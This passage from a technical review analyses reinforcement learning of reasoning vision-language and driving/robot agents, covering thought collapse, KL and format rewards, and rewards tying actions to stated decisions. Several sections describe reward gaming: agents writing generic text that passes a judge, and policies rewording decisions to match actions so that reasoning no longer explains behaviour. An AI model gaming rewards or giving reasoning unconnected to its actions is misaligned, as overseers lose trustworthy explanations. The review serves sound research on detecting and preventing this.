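S is 1 if the arm always follows the stated direction and 0 if the direction makes no difference. Researchers could measure S and question-answering scores in the original model and at intervals during fine-tuning to see whether the two decline together. A policy with a new action expert has no meaningful starting value of S, but researchers could still train it on the same robot data with and without gradient blocking and compare the resulting values.

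## How rewarding only outcomes degrades reasoning

Imitation at least gives a model an example of what to write before each action. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the result of the action gives no such example, and when the action succeeds, it reinforces the reasoning trace too, even if the trace was false or had no effect.

### Weighting the thought against the action

Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early recipe for this kind of training. Their 7-billion-parameter model looks at an image, writes a "thought" (their name for the reasoning trace) and names an action, which a program then carries out. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the probability of an output. PPO needs a log-probability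 for the action, which they calculated as

log π(a | o) ← λ · log π(z | o) + log π(a | z, o)

with λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 gives the exact log-probability of the thought and the action together. A smaller λ reduces the thought's share, and the result is then a weighting, no longer a true probability.

They scaled down the thought's log-probability because a thought has many more tokens than an action. Suppose a thought has 100 tokens and an action has 5, and an update raises the log-probability of every token by 0.002. The thought's total rises by 0.2 and the action's by 0.01. If the thought's weight, λ, is 1, PPO computes a combined probability ratio of e^0.21, or 1.23. If PPO limits increases to 10%, it stops reinforcing this example, although the action has become only 1% more likely. With λ = 0.3, the ratio is e^0.07, or 1.07, and learning can continue.

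On a simple number game, training worked with λ between 0.3 and 0.5 but failed at 0.7 or above and at 0.1 or below. When λ is near zero, the reward hardly trains the thought. With a suitable λ, reasoning raised average success from 24.3% to 45.5% on four card and number games, and from 16.3% to 21.7% on ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks. But λ only sets how strongly the reward affects the thought as a whole. Every token in a thought still gets the same credit, whether it correctly identifies a card or misreads one.

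### Why the reward gives the words so little guidance

Let R(o, a) be the reward for an action. The average reward after the policy has written the trace z is

Q(o, z) = Σₐ π(a | z, o) · R(o, a)

Training can favour one trace over another only if their values of Q differ. If the policy bypasses its text, π(a | z, o) is the same for every z, and so is Q. A trace may still get credit when a lucky action follows it, but this averages out over many samples. The reward then doesn't push the text in any consistent direction, and the text can drift as other parts of training change the shared weights. This fits a hypothesis in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) that outcome rewards produce thinking only when a thought raises the expected value of what the model does next.

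A policy that does follow its text gets more guidance, because traces that lead to bad actions receive less reward. Even then, the reward can't separate a true reason from a false one if both lead to the same action. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in models that draw a box around the object a person needs. When rewarded for the position of the box, the models sometimes drew the right box after reasoning that pointed to a different object, which Sun and colleagues call "thinking drift".

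### Thought collapse

In March 2025, Wei, Yang and colleagues reported in *GTR* that the reasoning itself could break down. They applied Zhai and colleagues' method to Points24, a game in which the agent sees four playing cards and builds a formula equal to 24, one number or symbol at a time. The reward is 10 for a correct formula and −1 for an illegal move or a wrong formula. They also used ALFWorld, but removed the written descriptions of each scene so that the agent had to rely on the images. In ALFWorld the agent also earned small rewards for reaching sub-goals, so even rewarding intermediate progress may not guide the thoughts.

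During training, the agents' thoughts became less varied, were left incomplete and stopped matching the scene. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. In one Points24 episode, the agent was stuck for seven steps at the unfinished formula "(10-". The cards stayed the same, but the agent listed five different hands in its thoughts. At each step, it wrote an equation for the cards it had listed, sometimes a wrong one (such as (10 − 8) × (5 + 6), which equals 22, not 24), and then chose an illegal number. In ALFWorld, an agent looking for a keychain repeatedly wrote that the image gave no useful information and chose to "look" again.

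At each of those seven steps in Points24, the agent played the number its thought had named, but the thoughts were no longer grounded in the image. A measure of agreement between thought and action would therefore have missed the collapse.

A 13-billion-parameter model collapsed too, and doubling the training to 30,000 steps didn't help. The clearest evidence that outcome rewards can do harm comes from a later experiment with a stronger model in Wei, Yang and colleagues' *GTR-Turbo* (2025). The model solved 22% of Points24 games after supervised fine-tuning, but only 3.5% after outcome-only reinforcement learning.

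Collapse isn't inevitable. Wei and colleagues didn't see it in three easier games, which usually take no more than five steps. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and sparse rewards in four environments. Success on EZPoints, a two-card version of Points24, rose from 1.6% to 81.3%, so a low starting success rate alone doesn't cause collapse. The model also improved by up to about 11 percentage points at answering questions about the scene, such as how many holes a map contained. Supervised fine-tuning on expert play brought no such gain.

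Zhang and colleagues' tests of the network's internal states suggest that the image encoder hardly changed, while the language layers made better use of its output. The researchers didn't score the thoughts, though, and a policy can learn to extract more from an image without writing more accurate text, especially if it doesn't need that text to act. Reasoning seems most likely to degrade on long tasks with few successes, but no study has yet varied task length and success rate separately.

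### Rewriting each thought

Wei and colleagues' remedy, Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), adds a second model that checks the agent's thought at every step and, if it is wrong, writes a new one. For Points24, this model was GPT-4o. It receives the image, the current formula and the thought, and checks whether the agent has read the cards correctly, chosen a workable formula and picked the right next symbol. It can also call a program that finds every correct formula for the four cards.

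The agent then learns from two losses at once:

loss = L_PPO(o, a) − Σₜ log π(ẑₜ | o, earlier tokens of ẑ)

Here ẑ is the corrected thought and ẑₜ is its t-th token. The first term trains the policy on rewards from the game, and the second trains it to imitate the corrected thought. Because the agent's mistakes change as it learns, the researchers keep all past corrections and sample from all of them, a technique called DAgger. They also reward correct formatting, penalise repetition and end games that the agent can no longer win.

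| Model on Points24 | Success |
|---|---|
| Starting model, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% |
| Outcome reward only | 2.5% |
| Imitation of corrected thoughts only | 11.0% |
| GTR | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o with the formula program | 13.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 4.5% |

Wei and colleagues report that GTR's success rate is three to five times that of leading models, but the ratio depends on the comparison. GTR's success rate was seven times that of outcome-only training, about four times that of Qwen2-VL and only 1.3 times that of its own corrector with the program. On ALFWorld without scene descriptions, GTR's best result during training was 17%, compared with 4% for outcome-only training.

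The "imitation only" result also bears on whether actions follow thoughts. The imitation loss applied only to the thought, yet success rose from 3% to 11%. Since a corrected thought names the next move, the simplest explanation is that the agent learned to write better moves in its thoughts and then played them. Part of the gain could also come from better card recognition, through the shared weights. Nobody tested this by editing the trained agent's thoughts and checking whether its moves changed.

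When Wei and colleagues removed parts of the method, the results showed that the content of the guidance mattered most:

- Without the formula program, GPT-4o's corrections were often unreasonable and the agent didn't improve.
- Scoring thoughts with a number, by a judge model or by rules, raised the average reward but not the success rate.
- Gradually reducing the weight of the imitation loss seemed to let thought collapse return, so the outcome reward couldn't maintain good reasoning even after the agent had learned it.
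- Without DAgger, early progress was good but later progress stalled.
- Imitating corrected actions as well as thoughts worked worse. GPT-4o sometimes approved an action that didn't match the thought, and copying it left the agent less free to learn from the game.

Part of GTR's gain therefore comes from knowledge that the outcome reward doesn't contain. It isn't a pure test of whether supervising thoughts helps.

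### Cheaper sources of guidance

Correcting every thought with GPT-4o is slow and expensive, and weaker correctors did badly. Success on Points24 was 6.5% with an open 72-billion-parameter corrector and zero with a 7-billion-parameter one. Wei and colleagues' GTR-Turbo replaces the corrector with a model made by averaging the weights of the agent's earlier versions, after discarding small weight changes and those that conflict with the majority. This merged model was more stable than the current agent and usually played better, so it could act as a teacher.

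In one version, the agent imitates the teacher's thoughts. In the other, the agent loses reward when its probabilities for the thought tokens move away from the teacher's, so the teacher doesn't have to generate any text. The overhead listed below is in addition to that of basic training.

| Training on Points24, stronger model | Success | Time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 4% | 86 hours | none |
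| GTR with GPT-4o | 41% | 191 hours | $308 |
| GTR-Turbo, imitation | 48% | 168 hours | $217 |
| GTR-Turbo, probability penalty | 54% | 89 hours | $115 |

This teacher can't supply knowledge that no earlier version had. The researchers warn that the method can fail when the starting model succeeds less than about 5% of the time, which would exclude the model in the first GTR experiments.

A simulator can also provide guidance, because it records the true state of the scene. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to compare the agent's description of the current scene and its prediction of the next one with the simulator's record. Together with a method that assigns credit to individual turns, this raised the average score on five tasks from 0.76 to 0.82. In some cases, the agents learned to write generic statements that passed the judge model's check without describing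 the particular scene.

*ProcessThinker* (2026), which studies reasoning about videos, scores each reasoning step without a judge or a teacher. The model continues several times from the step, and the score is how often those continuations reach the correct answer. This directly estimates Q for part of a trace, but the estimate is noisy and requires many extra runs. It would also give little guidance to a policy that ignores its text, because continuations from good and bad steps would succeed equally often.

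GRPO also gets no information about success from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. *PIVOT* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) found that this happened in 48.3% of groups when an untrained 3-billion-parameter model played Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its method trains the model to find the first action that made a failed attempt impossible to recover. The same model then rescores the attempt's tokens using this diagnosis, and the new scores provide a training signal that the final reward lacks. The average score on five tasks reached 0.90, about 8 points above standard GRPO after supervised fine-tuning. The paper measured task success, so it's unclear whether the reasoning also became more accurate.

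### Varied text that ignores the input

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, explain why the usual check for collapse can fail. Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied the output is. The total variety of the traces has two parts:

H(z) = I(o; z) + H(z | o)

The first part, mutual information, is variety that reflects differences between inputs. The second is variety among traces for the same input, such as the seven Points24 thoughts about one unchanged hand. Entropy monitoring tracks the second, which can stay high while the first falls towards zero.

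To estimate the first part, the researchers calculate how probable each trace is under every input in the batch. The true input should usually give the highest probability if traces depend on their inputs, but only as often as chance if they don't. Across training runs, this estimate correlated with task success at 0.39, while the entropy measures had weak negative correlations.

The researchers trace the problem to tasks on which all attempts earn similar rewards. The success signal from these tasks is weak, but other training terms, such as an entropy bonus, keep changing the model. Their remedy is to skip those tasks in each update. For a vision-language model playing from images, this raised the success rate from 19.5% to 79.0% on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, and from 65% to 77% on Sokoban. But success can rise while input dependence falls. In one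 comparison on text-based Sokoban, keeping only the best and worst attempts raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the researchers' estimate of input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

### Which part of the output a KL penalty protects

The KL penalty, a common guard against such drift, has two separate effects on a policy that reasons before it acts. The policy π and the reference model π₀ both write a trace and then choose an action, so the log of the ratio between their probabilities splits in two:

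log [π(z, a | o) / π₀(z, a | o)] = log [π(z | o) / π₀(z | o)] + log [π(a | z, o) / π₀(a | z, o)]

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over outputs from the current policy. The first term on the right doesn't contain the action, and averaging the second over actions gives a divergence for each trace. So

KL(thought and action) = KL(π(z | o) ‖ π₀(z | o)) + E[ KL(π(a | z, o) ‖ π₀(a | z, o)) ]

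where the average E runs over traces that the current policy writes. The first term protects the reasoning by keeping the traces for each scene close to the reference model's, including its mistakes. The second protects the mapping from thought to action.

Protecting that mapping is useful only if it was sound to begin with. Suppose there is an obstacle in the road and the reference model brakes with probability 0.9 whatever it has written. Reinforcement learning might produce a better-connected policy that still brakes with probability 0.9 after "brake" but with probability 0.1 after "continue". After "brake", the action penalty is zero. After "continue", it is

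0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.9) + 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 1.76

The penalty favors whichever mapping the reference model had, so here it works against removing the bypass. It would also be 1.76 if training did the reverse and turned a policy that followed the word "continue" into one that ignored it.

It also protects the mapping only for traces that the policy writes. If the policy never writes "continue" when there is an obstacle, training can change how the policy responds to that word in that situation without lowering the reward. But a researcher testing the policy, or a person correcting it, may insert that kind of unusual text.

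The relative size of the two terms depends on how many tokens each covers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which penalizes each token by the difference between its two log-probabilities. If that difference averages 0.01, 100 thought tokens contribute 1.0 and 5 action tokens contribute 0.05. A developer who wants to preserve the reasoning but fix the mapping would need a separate weight for each part.

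Existing methods apply penalties to different parts of the model's output. Yin and colleagues, who argue that outcome rewards made DeepThinkVLA's text matter more, apply one penalty to the whole output. GTR-Turbo applies its penalty only to the thought, leaving the action free to change. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a penalty to OpenVLA, which writes no reasoning, so the penalty covers only the action.

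Keeping a policy close to its starting model hasn't been enough to improve its reasoning. On Points24, Wei and colleagues found no stable gain when they replaced their improving teacher with the fixed starting model. Wang, Gui and colleagues found that stronger KL penalties kept the policy near its reference but did little to make its reasoning traces depend more on the input.

### What format rewards prevent

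A format reward is a bonus for output with the required structure, such as a thought in one field and a legal action in another. DeepThinkVLA's reward has one part for success and one for a correctly formatted trace. Such rewards prevent a problem that arises in Zhai and colleagues' system when the program can't find a legal action in the output and picks one at random. The executed action then has nothing to do with the thought, but training still reinforces or discourages the thought based on the result.

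The required structure can also improve performance. In *VAGEN*, the agent scored an average of 0.28 when it wasn't allowed to reason, 0.67 with free-form reasoning, and 0.76 when it had to describe the current scene and predict the next one. But when it had to describe only the current scene, it scored 0.56, mainly because it failed every robot-arm task.

A format reward doesn't check whether the reasoning is true, depends on the image or leads to the action, so matching the action to the text requires a different reward. A policy could earn the format reward by writing the same empty description for every scene, and Wang, Gui and colleagues found training runs with almost perfect formatting whose reasoning barely depended on the input. With GRPO, the format reward also stops having any effect once every attempt in a group earns it.

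## Training actions to match the stated decision

To reward agreement between text and action, a developer needs a program that identifies the manoeuvre stated in the text and the manoeuvre in the motion, then compares them. Training then makes matching outputs more likely. The reward is the same whether training changes the motion to fit the text or the text to fit the motion.

### Alpamayo-R1's three rewards

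After supervised fine-tuning, Alpamayo-R1's text and motion sometimes disagreed. In one scene, the text called for stopping at a stop sign and then driving on, but the path came to a halt and never resumed. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a further stage of training with GRPO and three rewards:

- Reasoning quality: a large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, receives the latest camera images, the reference reasoning from the training data and the policy's own text. It grades the text from 0 (unrelated or opposite) to 5 (same behaviour for the same causes).
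- Reasoning-action consistency: a set of rules compares the text with the path and gives 1 or 0.
- Trajectory quality: the policy loses reward for distance from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky motion.

The consistency check first converts the path into a sequence of meta-actions, with one label for speed and one for steering at each moment. The speed labels are gentle or strong acceleration, gentle or strong deceleration, maintaining speed, stopping and reversing. The steering labels are going straight, steering left or right (normally or sharply) and reversing to either side. A change to the left lane might become "steer left", a brief "steer right" to straighten the car, and then "go straight". The check then infers the intended behaviour from the text and gives a reward of 1 only if both speed and steering match those of the path. Text earns 0 if it contains no recognisable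 decision from a fixed list, as with "proceed with caution".

NVIDIA tested combinations of rewards on a version with 0.5 billion parameters, scoring the most probable of six outputs for each scene.

| Training | Path error (ADE) | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
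| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding the reasoning alone improved the reasoning grade but increased path error and reduced consistency. NVIDIA attributes this to the model learning to write fluent text with no causal link to its driving. A simpler possibility is that the text improved without a matching improvement in the driving. For example, if the car should stop but drives on, changing its text from "continue" to "stop" raises the reasoning grade and lowers consistency.

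Adding the consistency reward cut the path error to 1.92 metres, although neither reward in that run compared the path with the human driver's. Together, the rewards could still reduce the error, because the first brings the text closer to the recorded decision and the second brings the path closer to the text. Changing the text alone can't reduce path error, so the path must have changed too.

The reward's effect may not carry over fully to the path the car follows. NVIDIA uses discrete trajectory tokens in training, partly so that GRPO can adjust text and motion together, but at run time a separate action expert produces the path. A closer match between text and tokens helps only to the extent that it carries over to the expert's output. Incomplete transfer might contribute to the chance-level agreement that Manalu and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5, although their endpoint measure also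 has problems.

### Consistency as the only goal

NVIDIA's comparison has no run with the consistency reward alone. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, come close to supplying one. Their model, with 8 billion parameters, drives through roadworks, where cones and barriers override the usual lane markings. From three images and the car's recent positions, it writes its reasoning, one of five steering labels, and 15 future points 0.4 seconds apart. The reward is a product:

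R = R_format × R_consistency

The format score is 1 if the three parts appear in the right order and 0 otherwise, so a malformed output earns nothing however well its path matches its label. For the consistency score, the program computes the average turn along the path. With vᵢ as the step from one point to the next,

κ = mean of (vᵢ × vᵢ₊₁) / (|vᵢ| · |vᵢ₊₁|)

Each term is the sine of the angle between two neighbouring steps. The path counts as straight if |κ| is below 0.03, as steering left or right if |κ| is at least 0.03 but below 0.08, and as steering sharply if |κ| is 0.08 or more. The policy earns 1 if its label matches, 0.5 if the direction is right but the sharpness is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

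The errors below are in pixels, because the dataset marks each path on the camera image.

| Training | Error, first 5 points | Error, first 10 | Error, all 15 | Collisions | Label matches path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.74 | 3.85 | 12.10 | 14.66% | – |
| Reasoning added | 0.75 | 3.78 | 11.87 | 12.34% | – |
| Steering label added | 0.72 | 3.52 | 11.01 | 11.49% | 80.2% |
| Consistency reward added | 0.74 | 3.64 | 10.68 | 7.03% | 100.0% |

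The last stage brought agreement to 100% and reduced collisions by more than a third, so it changed the paths as well as the labels. The error over all 15 points fell by 3%, but it rose slightly over the first 5 and the first 10. Jiang and colleagues may be right to conclude that consistency alone is enough to improve planning, but they didn't run the same stage with only the format reward. The last stage also updated every weight in the model, whereas the supervised stage trained only small adapters, so the extra training could account for some of the gain.

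It's also unclear how much of the perfect agreement came from better labels. Before the last stage, the most common mismatch was a straight path labeled "steer left" or "steer right". The model could fix this by writing "go straight" more often, without changing how it drove. The published scores compare each label with the model's own path, so they don't show whether the labels moved closer to what the human driver did. The method's formula includes a KL penalty to keep the labels near those of the supervised model, but the researchers trained without it.

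Because the program averages turns, it may even teach the model to drop correct labels. A car that swerves left around a row of cones and returns to its lane turns left, then right, then left again to straighten up. These turns largely cancel, so κ is close to zero and the program counts the path as straight. A model that wrote "steer left" would get no reward for this manoeuvre, which is common in roadworks.

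The reward also compares the path only with the decision label, not with the reasoning that precedes it. A model could write that the cones are on the left, choose "steer left", drive left, and still receive the full reward. In Wang's poker experiments, most failures occurred between the reasoning and the decision.

### How rewording earns the reward

Suppose a car brakes 20% of the time, regardless of the text its policy generates. If the policy writes "brake" in a random 20% of cases and "continue" in the rest, text and action agree 68% of the time by chance. If it always writes "continue", they agree 80% of the time. Agreement is 12 points higher, but the car drives the same way and the text still has no effect on it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 in both cases.

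A little calculus shows why training would tend to go this way. Let q be the probability that the policy writes "continue", b₁ the probability that the car brakes after "continue", and b₂ the probability that it brakes after "brake". The average reward is

J = q(1 − b₁) + (1 − q)b₂

and its rates of change are

∂J/∂q = 1 − b₁ − b₂, ∂J/∂b₁ = −q, ∂J/∂b₂ = 1 − q

With q = 0.8 and both braking probabilities at 0.2, these are 0.6, −0.8 and 0.2. The reward therefore strongly favours writing "continue" more often and braking less after it. It only weakly favours braking more after "brake", which the policy must learn for the word to have its proper effect. This incentive disappears as q approaches 1, because a policy that never writes "brake" is never trained on how to act after it. If nothing else intervened, the policy would end up always writing "continue" and never braking, and its actions would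 match its stated decisions perfectly. A penalty for collisions would discourage that outcome, but it wouldn't stop the policy from rewording its decisions to match its actions.

A policy with a camera can even reach 100% without using its text, by predicting its own manoeuvre from the image and writing the matching label. WorkDrive's perfect score could have come about this way, or because the paths follow the labels. Replacing the label and computing the path again would distinguish the two. A single constant label can't explain the score unless nearly all the paths became straight, because Jiang and colleagues set their thresholds so that about half of the recorded paths count as turns.

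### Tying the words to the recorded decision

One way to stop a policy from rewording its decision is to penalise wrong statements. Under Alpamayo-R1's reasoning reward, a policy that writes "continue" when the human driver braked contradicts the reference and earns a grade of 1 at most. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores the declared action directly against the recorded one and penalises both missing and superfluous actions. It separately rewards agreement between the model's first prediction, which covers the next half second, and the longer path the model produces after reasoning. *Commit2Drive* describes a similar approach in DriveMA, which takes its meta-action labels from the human driver's later motion, writes the meta-action before the path and rewards agreement between the two.

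With these designs, a policy no longer gains anything by writing "continue" in every scene. But they don't force the policy to base its actions on what it writes, because it can still derive both the text and the motion from the image.

*RoboAlign* (2026) avoids the problem by rewarding accurate actions rather than agreement. Its vision-language model reasons in ordinary language and then outputs action tokens, and new wording is rewarded only if it improves the action. This reinforcement learning stage, using less than 1% of the data, improved results by 17.5% on LIBERO, 18.9% on CALVIN and 106.6% on real robots, relative to supervised fine-tuning. But the researchers obtained these results after adding a new action head to the model, so the gains show that the training made the model a better basis for control, not that the finished robot does what its text says.

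### Fixing the text and training only the motion

A developer can also keep the stated reasoning from changing during training. *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms with a method called CoRAct. Its mostly numerical reasoning trace specifies how far the gripper should move and turn, whether it should be open or closed, and at which pixel of the camera image it should end up. After ordinary training, the researchers freeze the whole model and train only a small network that chooses the noise from which the action expert starts. This stage uses reference traces computed from recorded motion, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing its movements.

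For each image and trace, the small network proposes eight starting points, and the action expert turns each into a motion. The reward is

R = −Σₖ λₖeₖ + λ · exp(−d / τ)

The first part measures how far the motion departs from the trace, with a separate error eₖ for translation, rotation and the gripper. The second part is based on the distance d between the gripper's predicted position after the motion and the pixel given in the trace. To find the predicted position, a separate component of the model generates a picture of the scene after the motion, and a detector locates the gripper in it. This component has no access to the trace, so it can't copy the gripper's position from the text. The constants λ and τ set the weight and strictness of each part.

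This training reduced the average gap between stated and actual movement from 0.401 to 0.171 centimetres and raised agreement about the gripper from 69.8% to 91.8%. Success rates rose less, from 47.5% to 51.8% on VLABench and from 73.5% to 75.5% on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. Adding the traces had brought larger gains of 8.3 and 4.9 points.

Fixed words don't rule out that the policy bypasses its text either, since each reference trace describes what a person did in that same scene. Another experiment gives better evidence that CoRAct uses its text. When the arm was failing, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the faulty trace, and the policy acted on the new version.

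| Task | Training | Success with own trace | Success with corrected trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert flower | Before alignment | 24% | 52% |
| Insert flower | After alignment | 26% | 66% |
| Chemistry tube | Before alignment | 22% | 40% |
| Chemistry tube | After alignment | 30% | 52% |

Corrections helped a great deal both before and after the alignment stage, so the arm was very probably responding to their meaning. Alignment increased the benefit of a correction by 12 points on one task and 4 on the other, but with about 50 attempts per figure, the standard error of each difference is about 13 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that Zhang and colleagues' reward increased the text's effect on the arm's actions.

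### Showing the policy what a mismatch looks like

Recorded examples nearly always pair a motion with the right text, so a policy can learn to act without using the text. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) attaches the instruction for another task to a recorded motion and trains a network to recognise the mismatch. It uses instructions that are neither almost identical to the original nor so different that the mismatch is obvious. Replacing both the instruction and the motion may produce a valid pair, so *CounterAlign* treats such pairs as unlabelled instead of wrong.

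A second network learns to tell recorded motions from the policy's own. If D₁ is the first network's estimate that motion and instruction belong together, and D₂ the second's estimate that the motion is a recorded one, the reward is

r = w · log D₁ + (1 − w) · log D₂

where w sets the balance between them. The researchers tested the resulting policy on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the usual LIBERO tasks. Compared with π0.5, average success across the four suites rose from 27% to 41% when objects were in new places, and from 25% to 41% when the task itself changed. It fell from 86% to 81% when objects only looked different.

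The instruction comes from a person, so the policy can't reword it. Kondoh and colleagues' policy also writes no reasoning, so the results don't show whether a robot would follow reasoning it had written itself. A developer could adapt the method by pairing a recorded motion with a reasoning trace that calls for a different manoeuvre in the same scene. The image would then be no help in telling right pairs from wrong ones.

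Foutter and colleagues describe a reward that applies this idea to a policy's own reasoning. It compares how probable the policy finds its path a after its own text z and after a text z′ that implies another manoeuvre. In logarithmic form:

r = log π(a | z, o) − log π(a | z′, o)

If a policy ignores its text, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero, so the car that always writes "continue" would gain nothing. Of the rewards discussed here, this one gives the most direct incentive for the action to depend on the text, but it doesn't ensure that the text has its normal meaning. If "left" made the car go right and vice versa, the reward would still be positive. A policy could also earn the reward by becoming less certain after any text that clashes with the image. Combining the reward with a rule-based check of direction would address the first problem, and using a paraphrase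 of z as a control would help detect the second.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, have a related aim but use internal vectors instead of words, so there is no stated decision for an action to match or for a policy to reword. During training, a slowly updated copy of the policy has to predict the recorded action, given the original's vectors. The copy also receives the image, so its success doesn't prove that it needed the vectors. They also leave out separate inputs for each action chunk, because those inputs would let the policy bypass the shared reasoning.

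### Did the consistency reward harm Alpamayo-1.5?

Chembu and colleagues suspect that a consistency reward can damage a model's understanding of the road. Their benchmark, CausalDriveBench, has 7,285 questions about real driving scenes, most of them yes-or-no. The questions ask which objects affect the car now, which could soon affect it, and which are irrelevant. At a green light, for instance, the light is why the car is moving, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter if they stepped out, and a van parked to one side has no influence.

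On average, ten driving models answered 48% of the questions correctly, and three general vision-language models answered 67% correctly. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of driving training, because several of the driving models use older or smaller language models. The best driving model scored 69.3%, higher than two of the three general models.

The researchers therefore compared four driving models with the general models they regard as their starting points.

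| Driving model | What its reinforcement learning rewarded | General model | Driving model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | Correct answers to driving questions, accurate paths | 66.0% | 63.8% | −2.3 |
| RecogDrive | Safe and comfortable paths, with the language model frozen | 62.9% | 54.3% | −8.7 |
| UniDrive-VLA | None listed | 66.0% | 54.9% | −11.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Reasoning quality, consistency, path quality | 70.6% | 36.9% | −33.7 |

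Chembu and colleagues blame Alpamayo-1.5's loss on its consistency reward, which they argue penalises any reasoning that doesn't fit a typical path, including correct reasoning about unusual situations. In their appendix, they call this a hypothesis and note that they had only three models trained with reinforcement learning and retrained none of them. They are less careful in the main text, where they attribute the nine-point difference between OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA entirely to reward design, even though the appendix doesn't list UniDrive-VLA among the models trained with reinforcement learning.

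The models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of one reward. OpenREAD was rewarded for answering questions about driving, which is close to what the test measures. Its small loss may therefore be evidence that this practice helped, not that a consistency reward does harm. RecogDrive builds on InternVL3, but the table compares it with the newer InternVL-3.5. The rewards listed for Alpamayo-1.5 come from the paper on Alpamayo-R1, an earlier model. UniDrive-VLA's 11-point loss suggests that supervised training on driving can lower scores by itself, and Alpamayo-1.5 also had such training.

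Alpamayo-1.5's score is also too low for lost knowledge to be the whole explanation. Guessing would earn 45.8%, so a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge and guessed would drop 24.8 points, not 33.7. The other 8.9 must have another cause, such as a habit of giving one particular answer, or replies that the scoring program couldn't read and counted as wrong. The results for individual question types point to such a habit. On yes-or-no questions about irrelevant objects, Alpamayo-1.5 was right only 16.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On another type, for which "no" is frequently correct, it scored 66.4%, compared with 28.9% for the general model. Chembu and colleagues attribute the 66.4% score to answer bias. The 16.7% score could also reflect a real tendency to treat every visible object as important. Asking each question again with "yes" and "no" reversed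 would help to distinguish this tendency from answer bias.

NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* lists question answering among the features introduced in version 1.5, so the low score can't simply mean that the model wasn't intended to answer questions. For three of the four levels of question, the activity in Alpamayo-1.5's last ten layers varied along only about 1.4 to 3.7 effective directions, compared with 43 to 58 in the general model, which suggests that the network itself changed. OpenREAD showed no such collapse. Alpamayo's training probably caused the collapse, but this measurement can't separate the effect of the consistency reward from the effects of the other rewards or the long supervised training.

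NVIDIA's ablation gives some evidence against the hypothesis. Adding the consistency reward to the reasoning reward left the reasoning grade at 4.5. However, the test used a much smaller model and ordinary driving explanations, so it could have missed a loss on unusual causal questions.

To test this properly, researchers would train two copies of Alpamayo from the same supervised checkpoint, one with the consistency reward and one without, and ask both the same questions. They could already run a simpler test by comparing the answers of the downloadable Alpamayo-R1, which has had no reinforcement learning, with those of its base model. If Alpamayo-R1 also scored about 30 points lower than its base model, the consistency reward would probably not be the main cause of the drop in version 1.5.

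## Rewarding every link from scene to reasoning to action

A reward for matching the stated decision doesn't cover the text before it, so a car could earn full reward for saying it will yield to a pedestrian who isn't there and then yielding. Foutter and colleagues, whose causal-chain definition of faithful reasoning appeared earlier, trained a driving policy with a reward that also covers the earlier steps. The reward comes from Pinocchio, a critic, which is a model that scores another model's output. It checks whether the scene description fits the image, the reason fits the scene, and the path fits both the reason and the decision.

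### Better paths without better reasoning

Before building the critic, the researchers examined whether reinforcement learning that improves driving also improves reasoning. They ran two Alpamayo checkpoints, from before and after reinforcement learning, on the same 200 driving samples. An annotator judged whether the two checkpoints' reasoning texts differed in substance and whether each text fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which checkpoint had the lower path error, sideways and along the road.

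The later checkpoint reduced sideways error most reliably when its reasoning was also better. But it often had the lower error when both texts misdescribed the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier text. For error along the road, it did about equally well with grounded and ungrounded text, as long as the two texts were of similar quality.

The path can improve without a bypass even when the text stays the same, because "nudge left past the van" describes both a clumsy nudge and a smooth one. A better path with worse text is stronger evidence of a bypass. But 200 samples in six categories make about 33 per category, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving gains inconclusive.

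Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in their box-drawing task. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the box's position corrected 539 boxes that had been wrong, but 85 of these (15.8%) had the wrong object name. Before that training, 6.5% of correct boxes had the wrong name. They used the name in the answer as a proxy for the object in the reasoning.

### The five links and their labels

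The driving policy writes the three-part trace described earlier (scene, justification, decision) and then 24 path points a quarter of a second apart. It first learned this format from text written by Google's Gemini, which had been given the human driver's path, so text and motion matched in the training data by design.

To train the critic, the researchers collected 40,000 traces in four equal groups:

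- Gemini's own annotations, which are mostly consistent.
- Output from the policy after supervised fine-tuning, with its natural mistakes.
- Traces in which a script had replaced the scene, justification, decision or path with one from another record.
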